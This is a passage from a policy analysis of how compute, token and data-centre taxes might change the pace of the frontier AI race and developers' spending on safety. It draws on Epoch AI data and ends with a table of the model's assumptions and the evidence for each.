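Company-wide shares are also only a rough guide to the cost of capability, since they include the cost of serving customers. Research may also be becoming more compute-intensive. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month as of October 2026. If these agents do work that staff used to do, a compute tax will apply to a larger share of research costs.

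The tax's effect also depends on whether safety work uses more or less compute per dollar than capability work. Suppose compute is 60 per cent of the cost of capability work but only 30 per cent of the cost of safety work, because more of the safety budget goes on people. A 25 per cent tax then raises the cost of capability work by 15 per cent and the cost of safety work by 7.5 per cent, so it works like a small safety subsidy. In the same version of Jensen and colleagues' model, it would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 80.5 per cent, again with spending unchanged. If safety work were more compute-intensive, the tax would make the race slightly more dangerous.

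### Which compute the tax reaches

A tax on training could miss most research compute. According to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, most of the spending goes on work other than final training runs, such as experiments. Final runs took about 12 per cent of MiniMax's research compute spending, excluding its video models, with a 90 per cent range of 6 to 24 per cent. OpenAI's share was similar. A 25 per cent tax on final runs alone would therefore raise the cost of research compute by only about 3 per cent.

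Such a tax might affect followers more than leaders. Companies that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final training should take up a larger share of their research compute. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes surcharges on the use of models at the point of sale, which would leave research untaxed. Higher prices would reduce customers' use, and developers could move the spare chips into research. At Anthropic, paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of compute spending, so a 10 per cent fall in their use could give the company's other work nearly 4 per cent more compute. The tax could then speed up the race, although lower revenue would also leave developers with less money for new chips and a smaller prize to race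 for.

A token tax can also be a fixed amount instead of a percentage. *Taxing the Machine*, by ranbeer, reports that the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens. If one developer sold a million tokens for $1 and another for $10, a charge of 50 cents would add 50 per cent to the first price and 5 per cent to the second. The fixed charge per unit of compute discussed earlier helped the developer with higher costs, but a fixed charge per token would help the one with higher prices, which may well be the leader.

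Ending a tax break can affect companies just as unevenly. Wyden's plan would end 100 per cent bonus depreciation for data centres, according to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Bonus depreciation lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, which helps most when they have profits to deduct it from. Alphabet and Meta would lose the benefit directly, while Anthropic would be affected mainly if its compute providers raised their prices.

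### How developers could adjust

According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a company might respond to a tax by using less of whatever the government taxes, switching to alternatives such as more efficient algorithms, or passing the cost on to its customers. If every developer saved the same fraction of compute through better algorithms, they would all recover some of the lost speed without changing their relative positions, but a developer that was alone in finding the savings would gain on the others.

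A tax on new chips would not affect chips that developers already own. Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and it isn't clear that their frontier labs use even half of it. These labs might avoid much of the tax for a while by taking chips from other parts of their companies. Anthropic rents most of its compute, some of it from Google, a competitor. Google's pricing would partly determine how much of a data-centre tax Anthropic ended up paying.

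Long contracts would slow the response further. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, under deals that last up to 20 years. If a developer must pay for capacity even when it goes unused, leaving chips idle saves only the tax. Anthropic has also built software that moves work between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. That software could help it avoid a tax on some kinds of chip, such as a tariff on imports, but not a tax on all compute.

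The size of any delay depends on the elasticity of demand for compute, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1 per cent. In the simple model, where spending stays constant, this elasticity is −1. There seems to be no good public estimate for frontier developers, and it would be hard to infer one from their spending because demand is growing so quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

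At those growth rates, the delay could be short. If a 25 per cent tax reduced compute by a fifth and compute purchases otherwise grew as fast as spending, Anthropic would make up the loss in about two months and OpenAI in about two and a half. Each would stay that far behind its original schedule, or fall further behind if the tax also slowed growth.

A compute tax might not delay the race at all if the supply of chips is fixed. Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited the production of AI chips in 2025. If factories can make only a fixed number of chips next year, and buyers will pay $100 each for all of them, a 25 per cent tax would force sellers to cut their price to $80, because buyers would still pay only $100 including tax. Developers would get the same number of chips, and chipmakers would bear the whole tax. Over several years, lower profits could discourage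 chipmakers from building new factories, and the tax would begin to slow the race.

### The rise in memory prices

AI chips need a lot of memory, which became more expensive in 2026. The price increase resembles a uniform compute tax because every developer needs memory. Researchers might therefore be able to use it to test how developers respond when costs rise for all of them.

Spending on AI hardware did not obviously fall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies was still on its earlier upward trend in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's compute costs rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to nearly $10 billion in the third. If total spending stayed on trend while each dollar bought less hardware, companies responded much as the simple model predicts, although nobody can observe what they would have spent at the old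 prices.

The price rise also differs from a tax because AI companies' own demand helped to cause it. High spending and high prices would therefore have appeared together even if developers were quite sensitive to price. *The Epoch Brief* also reports that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, which would have the same effect.

To learn how the shock affected safety, researchers would need to know what each developer paid for compute before and after prices rose, and how it divided that compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The disclosures Larsen and Dean propose, which independent auditors would check, could supply most of the data on how developers divided their compute. Researchers could then compare developers that had to pay the new prices with those that had long fixed-price contracts.

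Researchers would also need a measure of caution that did not depend on compute, such as the number of safety staff or the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Even then, they would be comparing only a handful of companies, during a year when public pressure and new safety rules may also have changed their behavior. They might detect a large change in safety shares, but they could not observe the disaster probability directly.

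### The assumptions and the evidence

The first six rows of the table list the assumptions of the original proof, and the last two list conditions that were implicit in the simple model. The directions in the final column come from the models discussed earlier.

| Assumption | Evidence | Effect on safety if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The tax raises every developer's costs by the same percentage | Doubtful. Compute was about 72 per cent of Anthropic's costs in early 2025 and 53 per cent in early 2026, and foreign rivals may not pay | Slightly worse if the leader's advantage shrinks, slightly better if it grows |
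| Only the ratio of performance decides who wins | Unclear. Data from past contests barely distinguish the ratio form from the difference form | Better in the difference form, if luck stays the same size |
| The chance of safety depends on the share given up, not the amount | Little evidence. In one study of text classifiers, the compute needed for defence grew more slowly than the compute used for training | Worse if that pattern holds at the frontier, better if safety needs grow faster than performance compute |
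| The prize does not depend on the tax | Doubtful. Taxes on tokens, revenue or all compute would reduce the winner's profits | Better if developers still have as much to lose in a disaster, worse if they have less to lose |
| No fixed costs that the tax could raise, so the same developers take part | Unclear. Existing developers have already paid for much of their capacity, but newcomers have not | Better if the tax keeps competitors out, worse if it brings them in |
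| Nothing important runs on calendar time | Probably false. Discounting, some hazards and some safety research do not slow down with compute | Often better if safety research keeps its pace, worse if delay mainly prolongs exposure to dangerous systems |
| The tax raises the costs of safety work and capability work equally | Unknown. It depends on how much compute each kind of work uses per dollar | Better if safety work uses less compute, worse if it uses more |
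| The tax reduces the compute that goes into the race | Doubtful for token taxes, and for any tax while the supply of chips is fixed | Little change if research compute stays the same, worse if developers protect it by cutting safety compute |
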